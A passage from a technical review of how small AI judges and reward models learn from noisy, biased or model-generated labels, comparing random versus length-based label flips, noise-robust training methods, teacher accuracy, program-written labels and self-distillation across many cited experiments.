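| 25% | 0.930 | 0.678 | 0.885 | 0.722 | 0.804 |
| 50% | 0.894 | 0.636 | 0.878 | 0.619 | 0.757 |
| 75% | 0.872 | 0.548 | 0.743 | 0.724 | 0.722 |
| 100% | 0.542 | 0.441 | 0.480 | 0.668 | 0.532 |

The percentages in the left column overstate the noise. When a script replaces a clear preference with a random level, it reverses the preference three times in seven, produces a tie once in seven, and otherwise keeps the direction. Replacing half of the grades therefore reverses only about 21% of the clear preferences.

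The model still performed well, averaging 0.722 with 75% of the grades replaced. Ignoring ties, replacing 75% of the grades is equivalent to flipping 37.5% of them, so by the previous section's arithmetic each label carries a sixteenth as much information as a clean one. The 8,700 comparisons therefore carry roughly as much information as 540 clean ones.

Small differences in the table mean little, because the paper gives only one score per condition and the Reasoning scores rise and fall as noise increases. The drop on RewardBench from 0.843 to 0.804 when 25% of the grades were replaced may be partly chance, since the score on RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models, barely changed (0.654 to 0.655). The drop to 0.757 when 50% were replaced is harder to attribute to chance, because the RM-Bench score also fell, to 0.629.

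In a separate test, Afsharrad and colleagues imitated annotators with a poor sense of scale by moving training grades one level up or down. The RewardBench average was 0.828 with 25% of the grades moved, 0.829 with 50%, 0.808 with 75% and 0.846 with all of them moved. As noise increased, the models fitted the training grades less well, but their performance on clean validation data barely changed, so they were not memorising the errors.

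The paper calls these shifts systematic, but the direction of each one is chosen at random, and a shift of one level can never reverse a preference. The result is good evidence that a judge can learn from a teacher whose grades are imprecise, but it provides little evidence about a teacher that adds a level whenever an answer is long.

### Confidence falls before accuracy does

Randomly flipping labels should shrink a model's preferences without reversing them. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) measured both effects by training reward models on HH-RLHF with between 0% and 50% of the labels swapped. The reward models were based on DeBERTa, an older and smaller type of language model, and Gemma-2-2B. The DeBERTa model's pairwise accuracy stayed above 61% until 30% of labels were swapped and reached chance only at 50%. Its average reward margin, the gap between the rewards for the better and worse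 response, had already halved when 16.3% were swapped.

That is close to what the theory predicts. In these models, the margin represents the log-odds of a preference. A clean preference of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.20. Flipping 16.3% of the labels lowers the preference to 0.77 and the log-odds to 1.21, which is 55% of the original. Gemma's margin did not halve until 32.6% of the labels were flipped, later than the formula predicts, so Gemma was not reproducing the noisy probabilities.

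The lost margin matters little if the judge only has to rank answers, but it is important if a developer uses the size of the score, for instance by sending every near-tie to a human.

The models also relied more on response length as more labels were swapped. The correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. Labels swapped at that rate contain no information about which answer is better, yet the model's scores still followed a pattern. A leftover preference for some surface feature may also explain why Afsharrad and colleagues' model scored 0.668 on Reasoning and 0.441 on Chat Hard after training on entirely random grades, since such a preference would help on one category and hurt on another.

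### Some tasks and models tolerate more noise

Im and Li's theorem predicts that the amount of label noise a model can tolerate depends on how clearly it already distinguishes the two kinds of example. They tested this on sets of statements that either fit or don't fit a behaviour. The two behaviours were a "desire to remove safety precautions" and a "willingness to make acausal trades", which are deals between agents that cannot communicate. They fine-tuned Llama models with three preference losses, raised the share of flipped labels from 0 to 50% in steps of five points, and averaged ten runs at each step.

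To measure separation, Im and Li averaged the model's internal vectors for the statements that fit the behaviour, did the same for those that don't, and took the distance between the two averages:

| Model | Removing safety precautions | Acausal trades |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.2 | 19.5 |

On acausal trades, where separation was larger, accuracy stayed nearly flat up to a fairly high flip rate and then fell steeply towards 50%. On safety precautions, accuracy began to fall at a much lower flip rate, and the decline was roughly linear. The instruction-tuned 8B model was the most robust on both behaviours, and the 3B model was the least. Beyond a certain point, more separation helped little.

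These distances are small compared with the length of the vectors, which is about 140 for Llama-3.1-8B. That model's two averages are therefore only about 2 degrees apart for one behaviour and 8 degrees for the other. Im and Li's theorem assumes a large angle between the clusters, so the experiments support the direction of its prediction but probably don't meet its conditions.

A small student judge probably needs cleaner labels, or more of them, than a large one for the same task. The evidence is thin, because only one of the three models is smaller and raw distances are not strictly comparable between models of different sizes. But a developer can measure separation before choosing a student, with only a few hundred labelled examples and no training. The better results of the instruction-tuned model also suggest starting from a chat model rather than a base model of the same size.

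### A third of the labels wrong, mostly on close pairs

Aouad and colleagues treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, as correct. They used it to label 300,000 pairs of responses and trained much smaller Qwen3 models on those labels. To test a small model, they had it pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to a new prompt, then looked up the large model's reward for that response. With correct labels, the best reward a small model could reach grew with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, as their theory predicts.

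They then sampled each label, with errors more likely when the large model's rewards for the pair were closer. The label is wrong 5% of the time if the rewards differ by 3, and 38% of the time if they differ by 0.5. In total, 33.6% of the labels changed.

Peak reward followed the same trend when the labels were noisy. For the student with 0.6 billion parameters, the square-root-log curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward with correct labels and 95.1% with noisy ones. For the 1.7-billion student, it explained 98.9% and 96.3%. The researchers did not test their 4-billion student with noisy labels. With noise, a plain log M curve fitted the smallest student just as well (95.4%), so the noisy results confirm slow, steady growth but do not establish its exact form. These percentages also measure only how well the curve's shape fits, so a student trained on noisy labels could follow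 the same trend at a lower level of reward.

Although the error rate is one third, these errors are about as harmless as errors can be. No pair is more likely to get the wrong label than the right one, and errors are most common in pairs where a wrong choice matters least. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses a similar design and argues that it is more realistic than uniform flips, since annotators disagree most about ambiguous pairs. That describes careful human annotators reasonably well. For a model teacher, it captures uncertainty about ambiguous pairs but not any fixed bias.

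### Random flips and length flips compared

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compared random and patterned errors in *Learning Where It Matters*. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small model from 2023, on HH-RLHF with between 0% and 40% of labels flipped. In one version they flipped pairs at random, and in the other they chose pairs by response length so that the labels favoured shorter answers.

They compared three training methods. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the standard form of preference optimisation. Dr.DPO is a variant designed to withstand noisy labels. Their own method, GAPO, nudges the model's weights in the direction that hurts its preferences most, checks which pairs suffer badly, and gives those pairs less influence on training. The table shows how often each model preferred the right response on the test set, in percent:

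| Labels flipped | DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr.DPO, random | Dr.DPO, by length | GAPO, random | GAPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 51.7 | 65.4 | 62.1 | 65.6 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 54.3 | 64.2 | 49.2 | 64.9 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 54.3 | 62.7 | 48.3 | 62.8 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 52.0 | 58.8 | 44.9 | 59.8 | 52.0 |

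Flipping 10% of labels at random lowered DPO's accuracy by one point. Flipping 10% by length lowered it by 11.6 points, more than flipping 40% at random did. Accuracy was slightly higher with 20% flipped by length than with 10%, so the exact size of the 11.6-point drop is somewhat doubtful, but length flips left accuracy lower than random flips did at every rate. This is probably the most important result in the section for anyone using a model as the teacher, because an error rate means little without knowing which labels are wrong.

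Dr.DPO beat DPO at every rate of random flips but did worst of all on length flips. At length-flip rates of 20% and above, it preferred the wrong response more often than the right one. A plausible reason is that methods of this type discount labels that don't fit what the model has learned, so they discount the correct labels once the model has learned that shorter is better.

### How much noise-aware training helps

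GAPO had the best accuracy at every flip rate, apart from a tie with DPO at 40% length flips, but it was already 3.5 points ahead of DPO with no added noise. Its lead under random flips was about the same, from 2.0 to 4.3 points. Cho and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to a reference model's, with a correction for length. With the original labels, GAPO scored 35.7% against 32.1% for SimPO, a method without noise handling. With 20% random flips, GAPO scored 27.8% and SimPO 25.1%. So GAPO seems to lead under random flips mostly because it is a somewhat better training method in general, not because it handles noise better.

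GAPO's weights only partly separate bad labels from correct ones. In a run with 20% random flips, 30.1% of the labels were flipped in the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights, compared with 16.9% in the fifth with the highest weights.

Pan and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing ordinary training against fifteen existing noise-aware methods and a new one, SelectiveRM. They converted human and model ratings to high or low labels, flipped 20% of the training labels, and trained a small three-layer network to predict the label from a frozen reward model's internal representation of each response.

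SelectiveRM matches labels to predictions in groups. A label fits well if the network gives similar responses a similar rating. The method then leaves out the labels that fit worst, in a proportion equal to the estimated error rate, and trains on the rest. The table gives the squared error on unmodified test labels:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | F-correction | ILDE | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
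| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.080 | 0.066 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.117 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.083 | 0.062 | 0.057 |

All fifteen existing methods beat ordinary training on all three datasets. F-correction, which adjusts the loss using estimated flip rates, helped least. ILDE, which softens the labels to reflect their uncertainty, was the best or joint best of the fifteen. SelectiveRM reduced error by 24%, 11% and 36% on the three datasets compared with ordinary training, but ILDE also achieved most of that reduction.

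On PKU-SafeRLHF, training with SelectiveRM also reduced error more than switching to a larger model did. Ordinary training had an error of 0.087 with representations from Qwen2.5-7B and 0.078 with those from Qwen2.5-72B. SelectiveRM had an error of 0.066 with representations from Qwen2.5-7B.

Squared error makes these methods look somewhat better than they are. A network that learns from labels with 20% random flips should predict 0.8 where the truth is 1, and 0.2 where it is 0. Even if it ranks every response correctly, its squared error is 0.04 and its average absolute error is 0.2. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the average absolute error was 0.273 with ordinary training and 0.074 with SelectiveRM, which looks very much like a difference in confidence. Some of the improvement therefore comes from predictions moving back toward 0 and 1, and the measures in the paper can't show how much comes from better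 ranking.

The gains were smaller when Pan and colleagues used the reward models to train two chat models to refuse harmful requests. SelectiveRM raised the share of safe responses by 1 to 5 percentage points over ordinary training. On one of the three safety tests, for example, Qwen2.5-7B went from 72.7% to 74.5%.

Using a noise-aware method seems to matter more than which one is used. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared several on simulated preferences. With 20% of labels flipped, its own method had a relative error of 0.285, and an older method that models the chance of a flip had 0.289. With 40% flipped, the errors were 0.612 and 0.634. The same simulations also show that assuming some labels are flipped has a drawback.

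None of this offers much protection against a biased teacher. Pan and colleagues argue that real labelling errors depend on the content, but the flips they added depend only on whether the correct label was high or low. They acknowledge that SelectiveRM may fail when errors look like a consistent pattern. SelectiveRM removes labels that disagree with those of similar responses, so if a teacher overrates nearly every long answer, the method will throw out the few correct ratings of long answers.

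### From reward models to judges that write

Most of these experiments trained reward models, but those by Im and Li and by Cho and colleagues tuned language models on preferences. How far the results apply to an LLM judge depends on how much text the judge generates.

If the judge writes only a verdict, the results should carry over fairly well. A judge trained with cross-entropy to choose between two verdict tokens is solving the same problem as a reward model that learns which of two responses is better, so random flips shrink its preferences in the same way. Im and Li's models, which give one of two short answers, are already close to this case. Unlike a reward model, which scores each response separately, a pairwise judge can favour whichever response comes first, so it could learn a position bias from its teacher that these experiments would never reveal.

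A reward model also starts with a new, untrained output layer, whereas a chat model can judge reasonably well before any training as a judge. A chat model may keep some of that ability if it is only lightly fine-tuned on bad labels. Long training on a small dataset can change all its weights and lead it to memorise individual errors, which Pan and colleagues' small network on frozen representations had much less capacity to do.

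Artificially flipped labels differ most from real teacher errors when the training data includes written reasoning. A script that flips a verdict leaves the reasoning above it unchanged, so the reasoning supports one response and the verdict favors the other. A real teacher that gets a verdict wrong usually writes reasoning that supports it. The student then learns from hundreds of tokens that support the mistake, whereas a flipped label adds only one wrong token. The error rates in these experiments are therefore a better guide for judges trained on scores alone than for judges trained on a teacher's full written judgments.

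## Small judges trained on a larger model's scores

A developer who trains a small judge on scores bought from a larger model doesn't know which scores are wrong, unlike researchers who add label errors with a script. The developer can only measure the judge's performance on a test set, whose labels may also come from a model.

### The first fine-tuned judges

Fine-tuning an open model on a commercial model's judgments dates from 2023. The fine-tuned models usually had 7 to 13 billion parameters. PandaLM was trained on judgments from GPT-3.5, and JudgeLM and Prometheus on judgments from GPT-4. JudgeLM's labels were scores with a written rationale. Prometheus's data also included a scoring rubric for every example.

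Small judges trained on a larger model's scores agree closely with that model on data similar to their training data. In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter reward model on 20,000 GPT-4 labels from each of two datasets, Prometheus and JudgeLM. It agreed with GPT-4 on 97% of new Prometheus pairs and 90% of new JudgeLM pairs.

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) found that fine-tuned judges did very well on test data like their training data, but concluded that they could not replace GPT-4 as general evaluators. It described them as task-specific classifiers, which are models that have learned to sort one kind of input into one set of verdicts. The judges had also lost much of their ability to follow other instructions, so the researchers could not test whether asking them to reconsider a verdict would help.

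Later benchmarks support this. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Crowd Comparative Reasoning*, report the accuracy of the early judges on RewardBench and four other sets of response pairs, in percent:

| Judge | Training examples | RewardBench | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM-7B | 300,000 | 45.7 | 48.3 |
| JudgeLM-7B | 100,000 | 46.4 | 49.1 |
| Prometheus-7B | 100,000 | 34.6 | 27.8 |
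| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted only | None | 78.2 | 66.1 |

Guessing would score about 50% on most of these pairs, so the lowest figures probably include many ties and unusable outputs. The comparison is also a little unfair because Qwen2.5 is a much better base model than any available in 2023. Still, training on 100,000 or more labels from a strong teacher did not give these judges lasting skill.

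A task-specific classifier can be a perfectly good judge if the task stays the same, and some recent work builds one on purpose.

### A narrow task with accurate labels

In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) trained a judge solely to decide whether an answer matches a reference answer. Their student is a 210-million-parameter encoder, a type of language model that reads the whole input at once and returns a probability instead of writing text.

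They collected answers from 36 open models on 15 benchmarks covering multiple-choice questions, reading comprehension and mathematics. The teacher, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, saw the question, the reference and the answer, and labelled each answer correct or incorrect. About one million of these labels, from seven of the benchmarks, formed the training set. The researchers also fine-tuned a small generative model, Qwen3-0.6B, on the same data with a similar amount of computation. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the teacher on test questions, in percent:

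| Benchmark | Used in training | Qwen3-0.6B, prompted | Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuned | Qwen3-14B, prompted | Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Yes | 50.2 | 94.3 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| SQuAD-v2 | Yes | 62.7 | 84.9 | 81.1 | 89.3 |
| MATH | Yes | 58.7 | 90.5 | 93.6 | 93.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | No | 56.9 | 87.5 | 97.0 | 96.4 |
| DROP | No | 69.3 | 90.5 | 89.5 | 88.2 |
| ASDiv | No | 75.5 | 95.9 | 97.8 | 95.1 |

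Fine-tuning turned a 0.6-billion-parameter model that was close to guessing on MMLU into a usable judge, and the encoder roughly matched a prompted model almost 70 times its size. Both also did well on benchmarks missing from the training data, although those benchmarks contain the same three kinds of question. Even the 33-billion-parameter version of JudgeLM agreed with the teacher on only 66.6% of MMLU answers and 45.5% of MATH answers, when any score above 5 out of 10 counted as "correct".

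With 100,000 labels and two GPU hours of training, the encoder did about as well on multiple-choice questions and mathematics as it did with a million labels. Only reading comprehension kept improving with more data.

These figures measure agreement with the teacher, so the researchers checked the teacher against people. Eleven annotators labelled a random sample of answers, and their 3,212 labels matched the teacher's 97.5% of the time. A third of the 80 disagreements involved answers that could reasonably count either way. The human had misread something in 19% and the teacher had in 17%. In another 22%, the teacher made mistakes on long answers with several intermediate results.

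Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues use the agreement rate to estimate how accurate the student would be against human labels. If A is the student's agreement with the teacher and ρ the teacher's agreement with humans, the estimate is

(2ρ − 1)A + 1 − ρ

For multiple-choice questions, the teacher's accuracy A is 0.977 and the student's rate of agreement with the teacher ρ is 0.975, which gives an estimated student accuracy of 95.3%. The formula assumes that the student is no more likely to disagree with the teacher when the teacher is wrong than when it is right. Without that assumption, the student's accuracy could be anywhere between 95.2% and 99.8%, and even the lowest value is acceptable because the teacher is so accurate.

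### How accurate the teacher is depends on the task

The labels were this accurate because the teacher was given the reference answer. Without one, the same kind of model can be far less reliable, and the drop is easy to miss if the test labels also come from a model. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on several sets of response pairs. It matched the GPT-4 labels in JudgeLM and Prometheus about 97% of the time, but matched human labels on only 80% of PandaLM's test pairs and 76% of pairs in the MultiPref dataset. These figures exclude ties and pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed.

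Judging research is harder still. Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026), in *TASTE*, tested models on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, with experts' choices as the clean labels:

| What the model judges | Model | Clean labels from | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an answer matches a reference | Nemotron-Super-v1.5 | 11 annotators | 97.5% |
| Better response, PandaLM test pairs | GPT-4.1 | Human annotators | 79.9% |
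| Better response, MultiPref | GPT-4.1 | Majority of four annotators | 75.6% |
| Better safety research proposal | The best model tested in TASTE | Experts | 60% |

Humans would agree with the experts on an estimated 77% of the proposal pairs. Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026), and two scored near chance and one below it. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would reach 60% about one time in 25, so it isn't certain that the best model in August was doing better than guessing.

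A teacher that is right 60% of the time would be a poor source of labels, because even if its errors were random, a student would need about 25 times as many labels as with clean ones. A teacher's score on a general benchmark is weak evidence of how well it judges a specialised subject. A developer therefore needs some expert labels from the actual task to check the teacher before buying labels from it.

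### Labels from programs

A cheaper source of labels might work as well as an imperfect teacher model. Huang and colleagues tested this with PAJAMA, a system in which a language model writes programs to judge responses instead of judging them itself.

For each dataset, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 short Python programs. Each one scores a response on one of ten criteria, such as relevance, clarity or use of evidence. The programs measure countable features like words shared with the question, sentence length, specific numbers and hedging phrases. The researchers then used 500 labelled pairs to choose how large a score difference each program needs before it votes, and to discard the weaker programs, which left 8 for Prometheus and 21 for JudgeLM. A statistical model estimates each program's reliability from the pattern of agreement between programs and weights its votes accordingly.

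The programs relabelled the same 20,000 training pairs from each dataset, and the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as a reward model on each set of labels. The last five columns are RewardBench scores:

| Dataset and labels | Label cost | Agreement with GPT-4 on new pairs | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, GPT-4 | $363.97 | 97.2% | 68.4 | 38.8 | 46.0 | 55.7 | 52.2 |
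| Prometheus, programs | $7.21 | 92.2% | 79.3 | 30.0 | 53.4 | 60.6 | 55.8 |
| JudgeLM, GPT-4 | $296.37 | 90.2% | 67.9 | 38.8 | 58.2 | 65.1 | 57.5 |
| JudgeLM, programs | $6.49 | 82.8% | 67.9 | 44.5 | 61.0 | 72.9 | 61.6 |

The models trained on program labels scored 3.60 and 4.05 points higher on RewardBench than those trained on GPT-4's labels, but agreed with GPT-4 less often on pairs from their own dataset.

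The programs cost about $7 however many pairs they label, while GPT-4's labels cost between 1.5 and 1.8 cents per pair. This cost advantage is dated, though, because GPT-4 is an old and expensive teacher. In the same paper, the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct matched GPT-4's labels on about 98% of test pairs in both datasets while judging 8 to 11 pairs per second on a single GPU. At that speed it could label all 20,000 pairs in well under an hour.

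Programs also give the same response the same score every time, and they score each response separately, so the order of a pair can't affect the result. By contrast, swapping the order of two responses of similar quality changed the verdicts of nine LLM judges in 40 to 94% of cases. Programs can still be consistently biased, for example toward bulleted lists.

The accuracy result is weaker than it looks. The programs disagreed with GPT-4 on 11% of Prometheus test pairs and 19% of JudgeLM test pairs, so it would be surprising if their labels were simply better. All four reward models are also poor, since each did worse than guessing on Chat Hard. Both models trained on JudgeLM's pairs were at chance on code, and the whole advantage in Reasoning came from one set of mathematics problems, where the model trained on program labels reached 97.5% accuracy and the one trained on GPT-4 labels reached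 83.0%. The paper also gives only one score per condition. Showing that programs can replace a strong teacher would require a much better student model.

In both datasets, the student that copied GPT-4 less well did better on RewardBench, so close agreement with the teacher on familiar data can be a bad guide to performance elsewhere. One possible reason is that GPT-4's labels follow quirks of each dataset that the student can learn but that don't exist in other data. The researchers did not test this.

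### Scores alone, or scores with reasoning

A teacher can supply a score alone or its reasoning as well.

The most direct comparison comes from Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*. They had human scores for stories, essays, news summaries, translations and chatbot responses, but no record of why people gave them. To fill the gap, they asked the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to assess each item up to 16 times and kept the first piece of reasoning that ended in the human score. They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, either on the reasoning and the score or on the score alone. The table gives averages over eight tasks, where a higher Kendall correlation and a lower squared error are better:

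| Student | Kendall correlation with human scores | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.197 | 2.19 |
| Fine-tuned on scores only | 0.191 | 2.35 |
| Fine-tuned on reasoning and scores | 0.281 | 1.75 |

Training on scores alone did not improve the student on average, even though the scores came from people. Training on reasoning as well gave better results than scores alone on seven of the eight tasks. The exception was rating how engaging a story is, where the correlation fell from 0.275 before fine-tuning to 0.048 after.

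Some of the difference may have little to do with the quality of the reasoning, because the student was already a reasoning model and training it to print only a score stopped it from reasoning before it answered. A fairer test would add a score-only student that had never relied on reasoning. The filter is also lenient, since a model picking scores at random on a five-point scale would match the human score at least once in 16 attempts 97% of the time. A matching score is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning behind it is sound. Larger models still did better without this training. Four of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged a correlation of 0.316 when prompted with the original instructions.

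Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether better reasoning from the teacher makes a better student. Their teacher, GPT-4o, judged pairs of responses in two ways. In the plain version, it compared the two directly. In the "crowd" version, it first compared each with several other responses to the same prompt, then used the criticisms from those comparisons to reach its verdict. The crowd version raised the teacher's own average accuracy over five benchmarks from 73.6% to 80.3%.

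The students gained less. These are their average accuracies on the same benchmarks, in percent:

| Student | Training examples | Plain judgments | Crowd judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10,000 | 57.7 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30,000 | 60.3 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 56.6 | 57.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30,000 | 61.1 | 63.0 |

Richer reasoning helped every time, but by as little as 0.8 points. Training Qwen2.5-7B on both sets together, which doubled the number of examples, raised its average to 66.7%. That is only 0.6 points above the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had no judge training. The experiment didn't include a student trained only on scores, so it can't show whether including reasoning helped.

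Whether reasoning is worth the extra compute probably depends on the task. Deciding whether an answer matches a reference takes little thought, and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that writing out reasoning did not make even large prompted judges more accurate at it. Reasoning seems to help with judgments that are subjective or involve several criteria, particularly if the student already reasons before it answers. In that case, developers should at least avoid training the student to stop reasoning.

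### When a student beats its labels

As theory predicts, a student can be more accurate than a teacher whose errors are erratic. In PAJAMA, for example, the programs that served as teacher matched GPT-4 on 88.8% of Prometheus test pairs, and the reward model trained on their labels matched it on 92.2%. On JudgeLM test pairs, the figures were 81.1% and 82.8%.

Zhao (2023), in *Student as an Inherent Denoiser of Noisy Teacher*, studied how this happens during training. The task was grammatical parsing, where the correct output is a tree showing the sentence's structure. The main teacher was Codex, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model prompted with a few human-labelled examples. The student was T5-base, which has 220 million parameters.

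Partway through training, the student's parses of some training sentences were already better than the labels, because it had fitted the cleaner labels first. Correct parses follow shared rules, so learning one makes others easier to learn, whereas each erratic mistake has to be memorised separately. Further training on the bad labels then pushes the student away from its better parses.

The finished student still outscored its teacher, Codex. With 50 human-labelled examples, Codex scored 74.5 on newspaper text and the student scored 77.2, measured by F1, which reaches 100 when every part of the tree is right. On biomedical text, the scores were 62.3 and 65.6. Zhao then used the order in which the student learns to improve these results. He kept the labels it had fitted best, trained a second student on them, had that student relabel the rest, and trained a final student on the combined set.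 This raised the scores to 78.6 on newspaper text and 69.0 on biomedical text. Discarding the poorly fitted labels without relabelling them achieved most of that gain.

The method should also work for judges whose teachers make scattered mistakes. If the teacher is biased, the method is as risky as SelectiveRM, because the student would fit the biased labels early in training and the filter would keep them.

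A student may also beat its teacher because it knew more to begin with. Burns and colleagues reported this kind of weak-to-strong generalisation in 2023, when large models often did better than the smaller models' labels they had learned from. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. Each teacher had 1 to 3 billion parameters and had been fine-tuned on correct labels, and each student had 7 to 9 billion. The average accuracies were:

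| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Teacher | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the teacher's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

The student scored 3.3 points above its teacher, a little under half of the improvement that correct labels would have given. Some of this gain comes from the training method, which encourages the student to be confident in its own predictions and so makes it easier for the student to disagree with a label.

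Results for reward models, which are closer to judges, are less encouraging. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on soft labels from models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. In one case, a Qwen student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its teacher by 1.5 points on that dataset but by only 0.5 on another harmlessness dataset. A student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with a method that also encouraged confidence did well on that dataset but scored 0.4 points below its teacher on Anthropic's data. Penalising the student for moving too far from its original internal representations improved transfer, though not for every pair of datasets.

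Teacher and student came from the same model family in these tests, which may be one reason why the gains were small. Goel and colleagues found that students gain more when their mistakes differ from the teacher's. To measure this, they compare how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

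If two judges each pick the better response in 80% of pairs and their errors are unrelated, they are both right or both wrong in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs. Similarity measures agreement beyond that level, so it is 0.69 for two such judges that agree on 90% of pairs and 0.06 for two that agree on 70%. The judges that agree on 70% can learn more from each other, since one is right and the other wrong in 30% of pairs. The full measure uses the models' probabilities as well as their final choices.

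Across all pairs and tasks, the correlation between similarity and the student's improvement was −0.85. Much of this correlation reflects how far the teacher was ahead of the student at the start. When the researchers controlled for that gap, the correlation was a modest −0.35, which doesn't prove that the differences caused the improvement.

On test questions that the teacher got wrong but a student trained on correct labels got right, the student trained on the teacher's labels was right 71.9% of the time, so it was using knowledge it already had. On questions where the teacher was right and the student trained on correct labels was wrong, the teacher-trained student was right 42.2% of the time, so it had also learned something from the teacher that correct labels had not brought out.

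If two teachers are equally accurate, this favours the one whose mistakes overlap less with the student's, which will often be a model from a different family. Such teachers may be getting harder to find. When Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The extreme case is a teacher that is a copy of the student and shares all of its mistakes.

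## Judges retrained on their own raw scores

A developer with no better model to copy can still train a judge on its own scores for new examples. In the simplest version, nobody filters the scores and the judge gets no extra information. If training starts from the judge's current weights and uses its full score distribution as the label, the gradient is zero, so any improvement must come from another part of the recipe. Yasunaga and colleagues reported such an improvement in December 2024.

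### A judge trained on 20,000 of its own scores

The researchers started from the base version of Llama 3 8B, which has had no chat training. Llama models wrote two responses to each of 2,000 prompts, and human annotators scored all 4,000 responses from 0 to 10. The researchers fine-tuned the base model on these scores to judge responses without reasoning first, since reasoning first had worked about equally well. They took the judge's score to be its expected score over the range 0 to 10.

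The new examples were synthetic. The base model wrote new prompts after seeing a few real ones, and fine-tuned versions of the same model answered them. The judge scored 20,000 of these prompt-response pairs and then trained further on its own scores. The RewardBench results were:

| Judge | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with three examples in the prompt, integer score | 0.492 | 0.601 | 0.372 | 0.627 | 0.447 |
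| Fine-tuned on human scores, integer score | 0.669 | 0.777 | 0.357 | 0.719 | 0.703 |
| Fine-tuned on human scores, expected score | 0.846 | 0.933 | 0.550 | 0.870 | 0.889 |
| The same, after self-distillation | 0.863 | 0.922 | 0.537 | 0.870 | 0.924 |

Switching from integer to expected scores helped ten times as much as self-distillation and required no training. Some of that gain probably comes from how the benchmark scored ties. The integer judge scored 0.357 on Chat Hard, well below the 0.5 that guessing would give, which suggests that ties counted as errors. If a quarter of all pairs were tied, half credit for ties would raise the integer judge from 0.669 to 0.794, and the expected score would be only 5 points ahead.

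Self-distillation added 1.7 points, all of it from Reasoning. The judge got about 50 more of the 1,431 Reasoning pairs right, 4 fewer in Chat and 6 fewer in Chat Hard. The size of the overall gain therefore depends on how heavily the average weights Reasoning. The usual average, the mean of the four category scores, rises only from 0.811 to 0.813. The table's averages differ from these means and are closer to the averages weighted by the number of pairs in each category, which are 0.838 before self-distillation and 0.851 after it.

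With 2,985 pairs, each average has a standard error of about 0.6 points. If the two judges' errors were independent, the difference between their averages would have a standard error of 0.9 points, and the 1.7-point gain would be a little under two standard errors. The standard error of the difference is probably smaller because both judges were tested on the same pairs. The gain in Reasoning is about three standard errors, so the choice of test pairs is unlikely to explain it. The losses in Chat and Chat Hard could easily be due to chance.

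These estimates leave out the randomness of training, which could matter more. When trained on slightly shifted grades, Afsharrad and colleagues' reward models varied by nearly 4 points on RewardBench, with no clear trend. A single set of mathematics problems can also make reasoning scores jump, as it did for Huang and colleagues. Yasunaga and colleagues give one result per judge, without repeated runs or error bars.

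They also don't specify the form of the training targets, which determines whether training could have changed the judge at all. Take the two answers from Section 1, with expected scores of 7.4 and 6.2 and a most likely digit of 7 for both:

| Training target | First answer | Second answer | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | Its own probabilities | Its own probabilities | None |
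| Most likely digit | 7 | 7 | The difference disappears |
| Rounded expected score | 7 | 6 | The difference survives, and the judge becomes more certain of each score |

Rounding the expected score adds no information about which answer is better, but it moves the printed score towards what the whole distribution already implied. Training on thousands of rounded scores might also help the judge score new answers if it learns the general pattern behind them and loses some erratic variation, but nobody has shown that this happened here.

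### Relabelling with a fresh copy

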